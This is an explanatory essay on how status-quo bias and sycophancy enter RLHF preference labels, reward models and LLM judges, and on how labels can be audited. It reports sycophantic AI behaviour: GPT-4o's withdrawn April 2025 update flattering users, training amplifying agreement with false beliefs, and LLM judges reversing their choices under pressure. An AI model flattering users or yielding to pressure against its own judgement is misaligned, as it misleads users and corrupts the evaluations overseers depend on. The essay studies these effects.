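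Training magnifies real differences in quality as well as the bias, so the outcome depends on which is larger. In the earlier example, the new reply was better by 0.3, but a bias of θ = 0.5 cut its share of the labels from 57% to 45%. If β were 0.1 and the model started out equally likely to produce either kind of reply, training on unbiased labels would lead it to produce the new kind 95% of the time. If the reward model learned the whole bias, that would fall to 12%.

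Real training doesn't reach these figures. The formula describes the best possible model for a given reward, which a developer won't reach with a limited number of updates. A language model also can't adjust the probability of each reply separately, because the same weights produce them all. When Ferrara and colleagues added a bias of about 1 to their labels, DPO raised the probability of the favoured attribute from 0.5 to 0.96, a large shift but well short of certainty.

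Some developers use the reward model differently, in best-of-N sampling. They draw N replies from the language model and keep the one with the highest score. This limits how much more common a feature can become. If a feature appears in 1% of replies, there is a 53% chance that none of 64 candidates will have it, so best-of-64 can select it at most 47% of the time, however much it raises the score.

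### When labels reward agreement

The most detailed theory of this kind of growth concerns raters who favour replies that agree with the user. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, count a reply as sycophantic if it endorses a false belief that the user has stated or implied. For a given prompt, let p be the starting model's chance of giving such a reply. After training to the optimum, this chance changes by

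p × (1 − p) × (M₁ − M₀) / Z

M₁ is the average of e^(r/β) over the starting model's agreeing replies, M₀ is the average over its other replies, and Z is the average over all its replies. (Shapira and colleagues write β for what is 1/β here.) Z is always positive, so sycophancy grows if M₁ is larger than M₀ and shrinks if M₁ is smaller.

The size of the change depends on the starting model. If it almost never agrees with the false belief, p × (1 − p) is close to zero and the change is small. Suppose that agreeing replies score 0.5 higher than the others and β is 0.1. A model that starts out agreeing 1% of the time ends up agreeing 60% of the time, while one that starts at 0.01% ends up at about 1.5%. So biased labels should do the most harm where the starting model already gives both kinds of reply.

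Only the average rewards matter when β is large, so sycophancy grows if agreeing replies score higher on average than corrections, but a few very high scores can decide the outcome when β is small. Suppose every correction scores 0, while 99% of agreeing replies score −0.2 and 1% score 0.8. Corrections have the higher average, and training at β = 1 makes the model agree less often. At β = 0.1, the 1% of agreeing replies that score 0.8 dominate M₁, and training makes the model agree more often.

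Shapira and colleagues also trace the reward gap back to the labels. Only comparisons between an agreeing reply and a correcting one can create it. Raters' preference in each such pair can be expressed as the log-odds that they choose the agreeing reply. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters, agreeing replies get the higher average reward exactly when these log-odds, averaged over the pairs the starting model would produce, are positive. The average can be negative even if raters prefer agreement in most pairs. If they choose the agreeing reply 55% of the time in nine pairs and 5% of the time in a tenth, the average log-odds are −0.11, because the strong preference for correction in the tenth pair outweighs the slight preference for agreement in the other nine.

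The same calculation works for status-quo bias if we replace agreement with the mark of the status quo. If the reward model can detect the mark from the text, the average log-odds equal the marked replies' average lead in quality plus θ. Weak training therefore moves the model towards the marked replies unless the other replies are better by more than θ on average.

To see how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the endorsements had the higher average score. They then tested best-of-N, which samples N replies, here from an ordinary chat model, and keeps the one with the highest reward score. As N grew, the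 chosen reply agreed with the mistake more often on those questions and less often on the rest, as the theory predicts.

This confirms that the reward gap predicts which way behaviour moves, but does not show that biased labels caused the gap. The experiment used reward models that were already trained, and these might also favour a confident wrong answer because they fail to detect the error. The theory assumes unlimited labels and perfect optimisation.

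The researchers conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the replies, because people who hold a mistaken belief will favour replies consistent with it. They did not test this conjecture, but it would apply to the comparisons that ChatGPT shows its users.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI has described a case in which user feedback probably helped make a deployed model more sycophantic. The company finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later, because the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

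OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says this feedback sometimes favours more agreeable replies, and believes that the new reward and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This fits the mechanism in Shapira and colleagues' paper, with one reward that favours agreement and another that had been limiting it.

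The case is at most suggestive evidence about preference labels. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update combined several changes, including ones to memory and to the freshness of the data, and OpenAI did not report the effect of removing the thumbs signal alone. A thumbs-up also rates a single reply and usually comes from the person who asked the question, whereas a paid rater compares two replies to someone else's question. The feedback also favoured agreement, which is different from favouring the existing version.

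### The pull of the starting model

RLHF can favour what already exists without biased labels. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that the penalty for diverging from the reference model carries that model's leanings into the trained model, even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly.

Suppose 70% of people prefer apples to oranges, and a developer wants a model to recommend the two fruits in that proportion. The reference model recommends apples 80% of the time. With β at 1, training multiplies the reference model's odds of recommending apples, 4 to 1, by the odds that a person prefers them, 7 to 3, so the trained model recommends apples 90% of the time. If the reference model had recommended apples only 20% of the time, the trained model would recommend them 37% of the time, and would therefore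 recommend oranges more often even though most people prefer apples.

In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, the reference model gives one option almost no probability and the trained model does the same, whatever people prefer. The researchers looked for such imbalances in two small open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, by generating two replies to each prompt and comparing their probabilities. The reference models usually favoured one reply almost completely, while the reward models' preferences were much more even.

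Xiao and colleagues suspect that differences in reply length explain some of this imbalance, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the reference models had extreme opinions. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so longer replies are generally less likely. If each extra token has a probability of one half, ten more tokens make a reply about 1,000 times less likely, even if it makes the same recommendation.

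Whether the penalty's effect counts as a bias depends on what the developer wants. Xiao and colleagues want a model's answers to match the spread of people's preferences, but only for questions with no single right answer. For an arithmetic question, a developer would rather have the best answer every time. The penalty also helps keep the model's text natural. When the researchers replaced it with a term that rewards variety, OPT-1.3B's text had a perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable text is) of 2,344 instead of about 7. They had to bring the reference model back to identify implausible replies. That version matched the reward model's preferences better than standard RLHF did, by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B on the researchers' own measure.

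The penalty and a label bias can also act together. Suppose the reference model writes in the current assistant's style 90% of the time, and a new style is better by 0.3. The table gives the share of replies in the current style at the optimum.

| | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased labels | 87% | 31% |
| Labels with c = 0.5 | 92% | 98.5% |

A developer can overcome the reference model's habit by lowering β, the strength of the penalty for departing from that model, if the labels are unbiased. But biased labels make the reward favour the current style too, so lowering β reinforces the habit.

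This example assumes the reference model writes like the current assistant. If a developer trains a successor from a new base model and new example answers, the reference model may have different habits, and the penalty will preserve those instead.

Later papers confirm that the penalty is hard to set but give different explanations for why models lose variety. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) cites several studies in which RLHF made outputs less diverse despite the penalty, and notes that a higher β keeps the model close to its starting point, which fits human preferences less well. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the lost variety to the goal of maximising average reward, which the penalty works against but does not change.

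These explanations are compatible because they concern different parts of the formula. The trained model inherits habits from the reference model's odds, and dividing by a small β concentrates its output on whatever scores highest. Xiao and colleagues also point out that, without a penalty, a model would always give a reply that 51% of people prefer and never the one that 49% prefer. The 2026 paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its probability, so that a model produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards. Training would then no longer need the penalty to prevent collapse, but the penalty would still pull the model towards the reference.

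### Random errors and shared bias

Wu measured how wrong labels affect a reward model. He took Anthropic's public dataset of 160,800 training pairs and swapped the chosen and rejected replies in a random 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of them. He then trained two reward models on the results, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion), several times each from different random starts. He tested them all on 8,552 pairs with unaltered labels.

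The reward margin, the average lead of the chosen reply over the rejected one, fell steadily. Wu estimates that DeBERTa lost half of it when 16.3% of the labels were wrong, and Gemma when 32.6% were. But accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the chosen reply scored higher, fell little at first. It dropped by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 with 20%, 4.5 with 30% and 17.4 with 50%, when DeBERTa did no better than chance.

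The Bradley-Terry model explains most of this. If raters choose the better reply with probability q and a fraction s of their labels get swapped at random, the better reply wins with probability

s + (1 − 2s) × q

A reply whose reward is 1 higher than another's wins 73% of comparisons. With 20% of labels swapped, it wins 64%, which corresponds to a lead of 0.57. The better reply still wins most comparisons as long as fewer than half the labels are swapped, so a perfectly fitted reward model would rank the two replies correctly. That model would halve a small lead at a swap rate of 25%, which is between Wu's two estimates.

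Accuracy can also stay nearly the same while many of a reward model's choices change, because newly right choices offset newly wrong ones. With 10% of labels swapped, accuracy fell by less than one point, but the model chose differently from one trained on the original labels in 11% of test pairs. The correlation between score and length also rose from 0.16 to 0.29 as the swap rate went from zero to 30%.

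The data already contained errors before these swaps. The dataset's labels match researchers' judgements only about 63% of the time, and Wu's own participants agreed with them 56.1% of the time. Wu also describes a serious scoring bug in UltraFeedback, another widely used preference dataset, that went unnoticed until a manual inspection months after release. Correcting it changed the preferred reply in nearly half of the examples.

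To test whether worse reward models lead to worse replies, Wu generated 64 candidate replies for each of 200 prompts and used each reward model to select the best of N. A separate reward model, trained on the original labels, then scored the selected replies. Selection by the model trained on unaltered labels raised this score by 0.335. When half the labels were swapped, selection did no better than picking at random, but the scores from the reward models doing the selecting still rose with N. A developer who looked only at those scores would think the replies were improving. The comparison somewhat favours the models trained on unaltered labels, because the scoring model was trained on the same labels. For the same reason, it can't reveal any bias in those labels.

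Random swaps are a poor model of status-quo bias because they don't favour either version. When the new reply is better by 0.3, a θ of 0.5 changes about 12 labels in every 100 and lowers the new reply's share from 57% to 45%, so the labels now favour the old reply. The same number of random swaps would lower the new reply's share only to 56%. Wu's thresholds of 16% and 33% therefore don't show how much status-quo bias a reward model can tolerate.

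In a further test, closer to status-quo bias, Wu again swapped 30% of the labels, but chose either the pairs with the largest reward margins or those with the smallest. Swapping labels on the clearest pairs left most of the signal intact, while swapping them on the closest pairs nearly destroyed it. Status-quo bias also changes more labels on close pairs, but it changes only some of them, and always in favour of the same version. Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, whichever version it favoured.

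### When the test labels share the bias

Developers usually check a reward model on held-out labels, which they set aside before training. This shows whether the model has memorised its training pairs, but it does not reveal a bias present in both sets of labels.

Suppose again that the new replies are better by 0.3 and θ is 0.5, so that 55% of the held-out labels favour the current replies. A reward model that has learned the bias scores the current reply higher in every pair and is 55% accurate on these labels, while one that ranks the replies correctly is 45% accurate. A developer who chooses the model with the higher accuracy will choose the biased one.

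Collecting more labels does not help. Add any amount c to the reward of every marked reply and subtract c from every rater's θ. When a marked reply A meets an unmarked reply B, the log-odds become

[r(A) + c − r(B)] + (θ − c) = r(A) − r(B) + θ

The c cancels, so both accounts predict every label equally well. Ferrara and colleagues prove that, when enough raters have judged the same pairs, a developer can estimate from the labels how much more biased one rater is than another, but not how biased the raters are on average. To tell a bias the raters share from a real advantage, the developer needs information from outside the labels.

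Agreement among raters doesn't show that their labels are unbiased, since a shared bias also produces agreement. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize, but have not yet tested, that stressful working conditions may also make raters' errors correlated. The developer would then learn less from each additional label than it seems.

The same problem affects the choice between an existing assistant and its possible successor. Suppose θ is 0.25 and a team finds an improvement worth 0.1 every month. If the team tests each improvement separately against the current version, every candidate wins only 46% of comparisons, so a team that releases only candidates that win a majority will never release anything. If it combines the improvements, the third month's candidate leads by 0.3 and wins 51%. OpenAI says that it tests many minor adjustments independently and then combines them into one model. If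 raters in the first round of such tests could tell which version was current, they might reject adjustments that would have won together.

After a release, status-quo bias starts to favour the new version. If the developer released that version because it was cheaper to run, raters might soon prefer it to the slightly better model it replaced.

Bias in training can also hide bias in evaluation. A candidate trained on labels that favour the current style will write more like the current assistant, so raters will have less reason to mark it down as unfamiliar. If the two then score about the same, it could be because the raters are fair or because training has already removed what was new in the candidate.

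Pairwise labels also fail to detect mode collapse, in which a model produces only a narrow range of replies. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that scores for individual outputs miss this problem because each reply may be good on its own. Likewise, a rater who compares two replies to one prompt cannot see that the model has given nearly the same answer to a thousand other people. If biased labels have narrowed a model's range, more pairwise comparisons will not reveal it.

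The GPT-4o update shows how training and testing can go wrong together. Before launch, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices in side-by-side comparisons and how much they used it. These results and most of the offline evaluations seemed good. But thumbs ratings had also been part of the training, so the user test partly measured how well the model had learned to earn thumbs-up ratings. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive results. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage. In this test, users liked the new version, so any attachment to the old one was too weak to outweigh what they liked about the update.

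### Language models as judges

A developer might try to avoid raters' biases by using LLM judges, language models that compare replies in place of people. Wu tested fifteen such models from eight providers, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1, to see how firmly they held to their choices. Each compared 200 pairs of replies and then received a follow-up message. In one condition, the message calmly stated that the model had preferred the reply it had rejected. In another, the message correctly stated the model's choice but said that the other reply was much better and asked the model to reconsider.

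Nine of the fifteen models almost always corrected the false statement, accepting it in at most 1.5% of trials. The other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33%. But the models could read their own first answer, with its reasons, so they only had to look back at it to catch the mistake. Wu repeated the test with first answers that gave only the choice, without reasons. DeepSeek-R1 then accepted the false statement 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. Three other models became significantly more likely to accept it, while six still caught it almost every time.

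Pressure had a much stronger effect. In the thirteen models for which Wu had clean data, the median rate of giving in was 91.4%. This suggests that developers should keep their hopes out of the judge's instructions. A prompt saying the team expects the new version to win could act as similar pressure, though Wu did not test this. The figure doesn't mean that nine in ten automated labels are wrong, because in ordinary evaluations nobody argues with the judge after it has chosen.

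Wu also reports that models accepted the false statement more often when their first preference was weak. He classed a preference as strong if it matched the human label and weak otherwise, so this result may reflect the models' disagreement with people more than their uncertainty.

None of these tests measured whether an LLM judge favours a reply tagged "current". A developer could easily test this, since a model can judge the same pair many times, with the tag moved and no memory of earlier rounds. Replacing people with models could also introduce a larger bias of another kind. Cheung and colleagues found that chat models favoured inaction more than people did, so a judge built on such a model might overrate an agent that leaves things alone. If the judge was trained on labels like those it is meant to replace, its agreement with human raters would be weak evidence that either is right.

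## When is a preference for the status quo reasonable?

Suppose an AI agent that handles a user's email asks for confirmation about ten times a day, and a rater prefers it both to a version that asks nine times and to one that asks eleven. Ten may be the best number, since asking too often wastes the user's time and asking too rarely lets mistakes through. But the rater may also prefer ten only because it is the current number.

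### The reversal test

In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) offer a way to decide when a preference for the status quo needs defending. They were writing about technologies that would make people more intelligent. Many people expect even a medically safe one to do more harm than good, for instance because smarter people might invent worse weapons. Bostrom and Ord ask them to consider a safe way of making people less intelligent. Most would expect that to do harm too, so they need to explain why neither more nor less intelligence would improve things. If they can't, there is reason to suspect status-quo bias.

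The argument assumes that the actual level of intelligence is unlikely to be a local optimum, a level from which a small move in either direction makes things worse. Intelligence can take many values, and only a few of them are local optima. Similarly, if an agent could ask anywhere from 0 to 20 questions a day and only one of those 21 numbers was best, a number picked at random would have about a 5% chance of being right.

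Rejecting changes in both directions is stronger evidence of status-quo bias when the changes are small, because a wider range of values is more likely to contain an optimum. A rater needs little justification for rejecting both an agent that never asks questions and one that asks about everything, but needs more for consistently preferring ten questions to both nine and eleven.

People also pass the test if they would welcome the opposite change. Michael Sandel, who opposes genetic enhancement, seems to think that parents should have less influence over their children's traits than they do now, so he is not defending the present level. The US President's Council on Bioethics was in a weaker position because, in its 2004 report, it raised possible problems with much longer lives and said it would not want shorter ones either, but did not explain why the present length should be better than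 both.

### Good reasons for rejecting both changes

Bostrom and Ord accept that a preference for the status quo can pass the reversal test. One possible reason is that the trait in question has already evolved to a good level. A heart too large or too small for the body would have been a disadvantage, so the average ratio of heart size to body size is probably close to the best one.

"The Reversal Test" (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes four limits to the argument that evolution has probably already set human traits near their best values. The environment may have changed, as it has for people whose taste for sugar evolved when food was scarce. The trade-offs may also have changed. A larger brain needs more energy, for example, but food is now easy to get. Evolution may never have hit on the best value. And evolution favours traits that help people to reproduce, which may not make their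 lives better.

The expense and disruption of changing can also justify keeping the status quo. The metric system may be better than American units, but the United States could still lose more by converting than it would gain. Bostrom and Ord warn that people easily exaggerate these losses, which occur once, while the benefits of a better system last.

Risk is a good reason to keep the status quo if the expected losses from a change are larger than the expected gains. Uncertainty alone is not a good reason, because a change may also turn out better than anyone predicted. Bostrom and Ord imagine a tribe of Australopithecus, early relatives of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern people. The tribe could not have foreseen benefits such as literature or music.

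The last reply is based on ethical views that say we should benefit people who exist now or will exist whatever we decide, but have no duty to create people whose lives would be better. Bostrom and Ord answer that existing people would also gain from being smarter, since everyone agrees it would be foolish to lower one's intelligence by eating lead paint. A very large change might turn someone into a different person, but children change profoundly as they grow up and we don't think that is bad for them. For an AI assistant, a similar reply would be that a developer owes more to existing users, who have built habits around the current version, than to people who might use the next one.

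### The double reversal test

Judgements about the risks and drawbacks of changing are partly guesswork, so status-quo bias can affect them too. Bostrom and Ord add a second test. In their example, a poison that nobody can remove enters the water supply and will cause mild brain damage. Scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to offset the damage, and people should surely use it. Many years later, the poison is about to disappear, and intelligence will rise above its original level unless somebody intervenes. Hardly anyone would want to add more poison to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord argue that if the higher level is good in this case, it would also have been good to use the therapy if there had never been any poison.

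The example separates two meanings of "status quo". Before the therapy, preserving the status quo means keeping intelligence at its present level. When the poison is about to disappear, preserving it can also mean not interfering. Someone who refuses to add poison has already taken into account the risk and difficulty of changing, because society would have to adjust to higher intelligence in this case too.

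The same test applies to the rater who prefers ten confirmations. Suppose the user's mail program starts to show five confirmation boxes each day, and the developer makes the agent ask five fewer questions to keep the total at ten. Later, an update removes the boxes, and the total falls to five. A rater who would now leave the total at five has some reason to think five would have been better from the start. If the rater would instead restore the agent's five questions because they catch mistakes, the original preference for ten confirmations passes the test.

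Bostrom and Ord give an example that passes in this way. Making everyone four inches taller would have no obvious benefit, and clothes, buildings and vehicles would no longer fit. People might take growth hormone to prevent a fall in height, then sensibly stop once the cause had gone.

However, omission bias can distort the answers. When the poison is about to disappear, people can accept the higher level by doing nothing, but somebody has to act to restore the lower one. Ritov and Baron found stronger evidence that people favour inaction than that they favour the status quo, so omission bias may explain some of the reluctance to add poison. The belief that poisoning people is wrong in itself may also explain some of it, though Bostrom and Ord ask only about consequences. A developer could check for omission bias with the email agent by adding a case in which the five questions return automatically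 unless somebody stops them.

### What does failing the test prove?

When Bostrom and Ord define the test, they say only that people who cannot explain their preference give us reason to suspect bias. Later they make the stronger claim that if people change their minds after taking the test, bias had affected their original judgement. This does not always follow, because a rater may have a good reason for preferring ten questions but be unable to put it into words, and may give up the preference under pressure.

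In *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, Clarke (2016) argues that Bostrom and Ord need to modify the test and clarify the burden of proof it imposes. He also argues that people can meet this burden in a way that Bostrom and Ord do not recognise, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they suppose. The Australopithecus example does not persuade him either, because he sees no good reason to think that modern intelligence would have made the tribe happier, although it would probably have helped them live longer.

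Raters can also give reasons that had nothing to do with their choice. In Wu's experiment, some raters explained why they had chosen a reply that they had rejected. So neither a persuasive explanation nor the lack of one proves whether a preference is biased. If a rater cannot say why ten is better than both nine and eleven, the developer has reason to investigate the label, but not yet to discard it.

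### Can existing be a merit?

Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, argues that some status-quo bias is rational. He defines the bias as a tendency to prefer something because it is the status quo, whether or not that is a mistake. If the bias instead means favouring an option beyond its merits, the preferences he defends are not biased. Neither definition settles whether being the existing option can itself be a merit.

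Nebel relies on a principle from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who held that we have reason to preserve valuable things that exist, even when we could replace them with things of equal or greater value. In the Book of Job, Job loses his children and later has ten more, who may be just as good but do not make up for the loss. If Cohen is right, it is worse to lose something valuable than to miss out on something equally valuable, so loss aversion is sometimes reasonable. Someone who opposes both raising and lowering human intelligence could then say that either change would damage an existing way of life.

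Nebel does not try to prove Cohen's principle. He accepts that other reasons can outweigh it and warns that people may use it as an excuse, especially when the status quo is unjust. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, conclude that Cohen's view provides no strong, sweeping objection to enhancing people, though it may limit how we should do so and may even support enhancements that preserve valuable human features.

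The principle also does not apply to everything that exists. Nebel imagines a genie who offers to move British traffic to the right-hand side of the road at no cost. Drivers would wake up with vivid memories of driving on the right. Many people would say that Parliament has no reason to prefer the left just because it is the current side.

People value an agent's questions only for preventing mistakes, so the number it asks is more like the side of the road people drive on than like Job's children. Cohen's principle applies even less to two replies to a prompt, since neither reply existed before the user wrote the prompt. The principle may apply when people value an assistant for its own sake, as some users of GPT-4o seemed to. Nebel makes a similar allowance for Coca-Cola's old recipe. He doesn't think it was valuable for its own sake, but says some people may have seen it as part of their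 culture.

### When somebody has tuned the setting

The premise about chance is weaker for AI systems than for human traits. *Normal Human Variation* (Kahane and Savulescu, 2015) says that largely blind influences such as evolution, rather than simple randomness, set the natural level of a human trait, so that level is unlikely to be the best by our own values. The developer of an agent has probably tried several settings and kept the one that worked best. If ten questions a day beat nine and eleven in good tests, the rater has a good reason to reject a change to either.

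The calendar example shows how both changes can make things worse. Acting without asking was worth 1 if the agent was right and −4 if it was wrong, while asking was worth 0. If the agent has a chance e of being wrong, acting is worth

(1 − e) − 4e = 1 − 5e

This is positive when e is below 20%, so the agent should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above 20%. With a threshold of 10%, it would also ask about actions with a 15% chance of error and give up an average of 0.25 on each. With a threshold of 30%, it would carry out actions with a 25% chance of error and lose an average of 0.25 on each.

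However, all four limits on the argument from evolution have counterparts in tuning:

- **Changed conditions:** If a new model makes half as many errors, the 20% rule still holds, but fewer actions exceed it, and ten questions a day will be too many.
- **Changed trade-offs:** A question costs more when the agent works overnight, since it may have to wait until morning for an answer.
- **Untried settings:** The developer may never have tested the best one.
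- **The wrong goal:** The developer may have tuned the agent for something other than what users need. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 had done well in tests with users.

Tuning is also a poor reason to prefer the existing number if it relied on labels from raters who favoured that number. Even if the tests were sound, a rater who votes for ten because they assume the developer tested it adds no evidence beyond those tests.

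### What the existing state reveals about people's wishes

The files, rooms and calendars that an agent works on also reflect the earlier choices of the people who use them. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, argue that an agent can learn from this. In their main example, Alice tells a robot to go to a purple door but forgets to tell it not to break a vase on the way. The vase is still intact even though Alice has been walking around the room, so the robot can infer that she has been avoiding it.

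Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, looks for the reward function that best explains the present state. For each candidate, it considers every sequence of actions that could have led to that state and adds up their probabilities:

P(present state given the reward) = sum of P(sequence given the reward) over all sequences that end in the present state

It assumes that people nearly always choose an action that is much better than the others, but choose almost at random when the actions are about equally good. The robot then maximises a weighted sum of the inferred reward and the reward for its stated task.

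The current state is stronger evidence of Alice's preferences when she has had more opportunities to change it. Suppose we start with a 50% probability that she cares about the vase. Each time she crosses the room, she has a 2% chance of breaking it if she cares and a 50% chance if she doesn't. If the vase is intact after one crossing, the probability that she cares rises to 66%. If it is intact after five, the probability is 97%. If the vase stands in a corner where she never walks, the probability stays at 50%.

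In small simulated worlds, Shah and colleagues compared their algorithm with two simpler ways of discouraging side effects. One penalised any departure from the present state, and the other penalised making other states harder to reach. All three protected the vase. But when the room also contained a moving toy train, the penalty for any departure led the robot to break the train immediately to keep it in place.

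The inferred reward could also favour action. In another environment, one of two batteries was gone and the train was running, so the algorithm inferred that Alice wanted the train to keep running. The robot then fetched the other battery for the train, even when its stated task was only to reach the door. Under either of the simpler penalties, the robot let the train run down.

The method has several limits. The robot needs an accurate model of how its world works, and the researchers chose by hand which features it could take into account. The robot broke a vase that was on its own route but far from Alice's, though it avoided the vase when it did not know where Alice had started. The algorithm also can't detect preferences that people did not have to act to satisfy, such as our preference for oxygen in the atmosphere.

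*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to simulated robots by training models to work backwards from the present state. In some cases, the algorithm could learn to imitate a skill, such as a cheetah-like robot balancing on its front leg, from a single state. But Lindner and colleagues also describe a case their method would struggle with, in which Bob's room is messy because he is too busy to clean it, so its state does not show how clean he would like it to be.

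People with status-quo bias leave things alone that they would prefer to be different, so an unchanged setting is good evidence of what people want only if most of those who disliked it would have changed it. Suppose an app lets users choose how often an agent asks for confirmation, and half the users dislike the default. If nine in ten of those who dislike it would change it, a user who has left it alone is 91% likely to be content with it. If only one in ten would, the figure is 53%.

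### What was the rater asked?

A rater giving a preference label may be answering any of at least three questions, and favouring the current version may be biased for one question but reasonable for another.

| Question | Reasons that count | Sign of bias |
|---|---|---|
| Which output is better? | How well each output does the task | The choice changes when the "current" tag moves |
| Which version would you choose today? | Quality, the cost and risk of switching, and attachment to a version | The rater favours the current version by more than these reasons justify |
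| Which version would you endorse after getting used to both? | How well each version works once habits have formed | Raters still favour whichever version was current at the start |

Suppose a new version of the email agent saves a user five minutes a week but takes two hours to learn. If the user needs the agent for only 13 more weeks, switching would save 65 minutes, but learning the new version would take 120. The user can consistently say that the new version is better, keep the current one today, and expect that they would endorse the new one if they were used to both.

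A developer who records only the choice cannot tell these answers apart. In the Bradley-Terry model, a switching cost worth 0.5 has the same effect as a θ of 0.5. A reward model trained on these labels may score the new version's replies lower because of the switching cost, and it will keep doing so after users have switched and the cost no longer exists.

Attachment can also be a reason to keep something without being a reason to judge it better. Bostrom and Ord describe an experiment in which researchers gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar and then offered to exchange it for the other. About 90% kept what they had. Bostrom and Ord do not treat this as clear evidence of bias, because the students may have become fond of their gifts, and it is not irrational to keep something you are fond of. But that fondness would not justify judging that mugs are better than chocolate. Similarly,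 a rater who is fond of the current assistant has a reason to keep using it, but not to say that its reply is better.

It is hard to know in advance which version raters would prefer once they were used to both. Bostrom and Ord cite evidence that people overestimate how long their emotional reactions to events will last, so raters may overestimate how long they would miss the current version. Attitudes to new things can also change greatly. *Cognitive biases can affect moral intuitions about cognitive enhancement* gives the example of coffee, which some countries once banned as an unacceptable drug.

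Having experienced only the status quo is not enough to make a preference for it reasonable. Bostrom and Ord report a study of Californian electricity customers in two groups, one with much more reliable service than the other. Customers chose among six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with reliable service, 60.2% chose what they already had, and 5.7% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the group with less reliable service, 58.3% chose what they already had, and 5.8% chose the other group's service. The customers may have been biased, or each group may have arranged its life around the service it had. Choices made after people from both groups had lived with both services would have been better evidence of which was preferable.

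Getting used to something can also make people content with less than they could have had. Nebel discusses the case of Erin, who wants to be a dancer, fails, becomes a painter and teaches herself to prefer painting. Her new preference may be good for her, but that doesn't show that painting is the better life for her. Similarly, a user who cannot turn off an agent's constant questions may learn not to mind them. A developer who imposes a change because users will come to like it may therefore be mistaken, and could also be accused of paternalism. Users' later approval is better evidence if they could have gone back to the old version and chose not to.

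## How can a set of labels be audited for status-quo bias?

An auditor who has only the labels cannot tell whether raters chose the current version because it was better or because it was current. Ferrara and colleagues prove this for any attribute a reply can have. Their theorem also indicates what else an auditor would need to know.

### What the votes leave open

This follows from the cancellation shown earlier. If we add any amount c to the reward of every reply marked as the status quo and subtract c from every rater's θ, the probability of each choice stays the same.

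The labels do determine how the raters' biases differ. If two raters judge the same pair and only one reply has the mark, the quality of the replies is the same for both raters, so any difference between their log-odds comes from their θs. Suppose that one rater chooses the marked reply 69% of the time and another chooses it 57% of the time, on pairs with the same gap in quality. Their log-odds are 0.8 and 0.3, and all of these accounts fit equally well:

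| Quality lead of the marked replies | θ of one rater | θ of the other |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 | −0.5 |

The raters' biases differ by 0.5 in every row. But in the top row both raters favour the status quo, and in the bottom row one is impartial and the other favours whatever is new.

The theorem requires some overlap in the raters' work. Two raters are linked if they have both judged the same pair of a marked and an unmarked reply. If these links connect all the raters, directly or through others, an auditor can compare any two of them. If one team labels only English replies and another only Spanish ones, no link joins the teams, and an auditor can compare raters within each team but not across them. An auditor can't estimate θ for a rater who has never judged a pair with one marked reply. The estimate of θ grows without limit for a rater who chose the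 marked reply every time.

An auditor can therefore find the raters who lean furthest towards the current version and exclude their labels. That lowers the average θ of the remaining raters, but the auditor still won't know whether it is zero. BA-DPO, the training method in the same paper, does estimate the average, but it counts the raters' shared liking for the attribute as bias, and the auditor is trying to find out whether it is.

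Ferrara and colleagues leave one solution to future work, which is to include some raters known to be unbiased. Since θ is zero for these raters, their labels measure the real difference in quality, and the auditor can then work out everyone else's θ. Such raters would be hard to find if the suspected bias is towards familiar wording, because everyone finds some wording familiar from what they have read. If the suspected bias is towards a "current" tag, the auditor can hide the tag from some raters so that it can't influence them.

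### Watching people choose, and intervening

A similar problem arises when the people under study learn from experience. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a user who repeatedly chooses among several options and learns how good each one is from its successes and failures. An observer sees the choices but not the outcomes.

Suppose an option works half the time, and its user recognises every success but mistakes one failure in five for a success. The option seems to this user to work 60% of the time, so they behave exactly like an unbiased person whose option really does work 60% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that, with a fixed rate of misreading like this one, no method that uses only the choices can tell the two people apart better than guessing, however long they are observed.

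Intervention helps detect a different bias, confirmation bias, which leads a user to discount failures more heavily the surer they are that an option is good. If the observer makes that option fail many times in a row, an unbiased user will give up on it and a biased one will keep choosing it. If the user was confident enough at the start, the observer can make the risk of confusing the two types as small as they like by extending the run of failures.

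The same run of failures may not reveal a fixed rate of misreading. A user who overlooks some successes but never misreads a failure will read each forced failure correctly and react as an unbiased person would.

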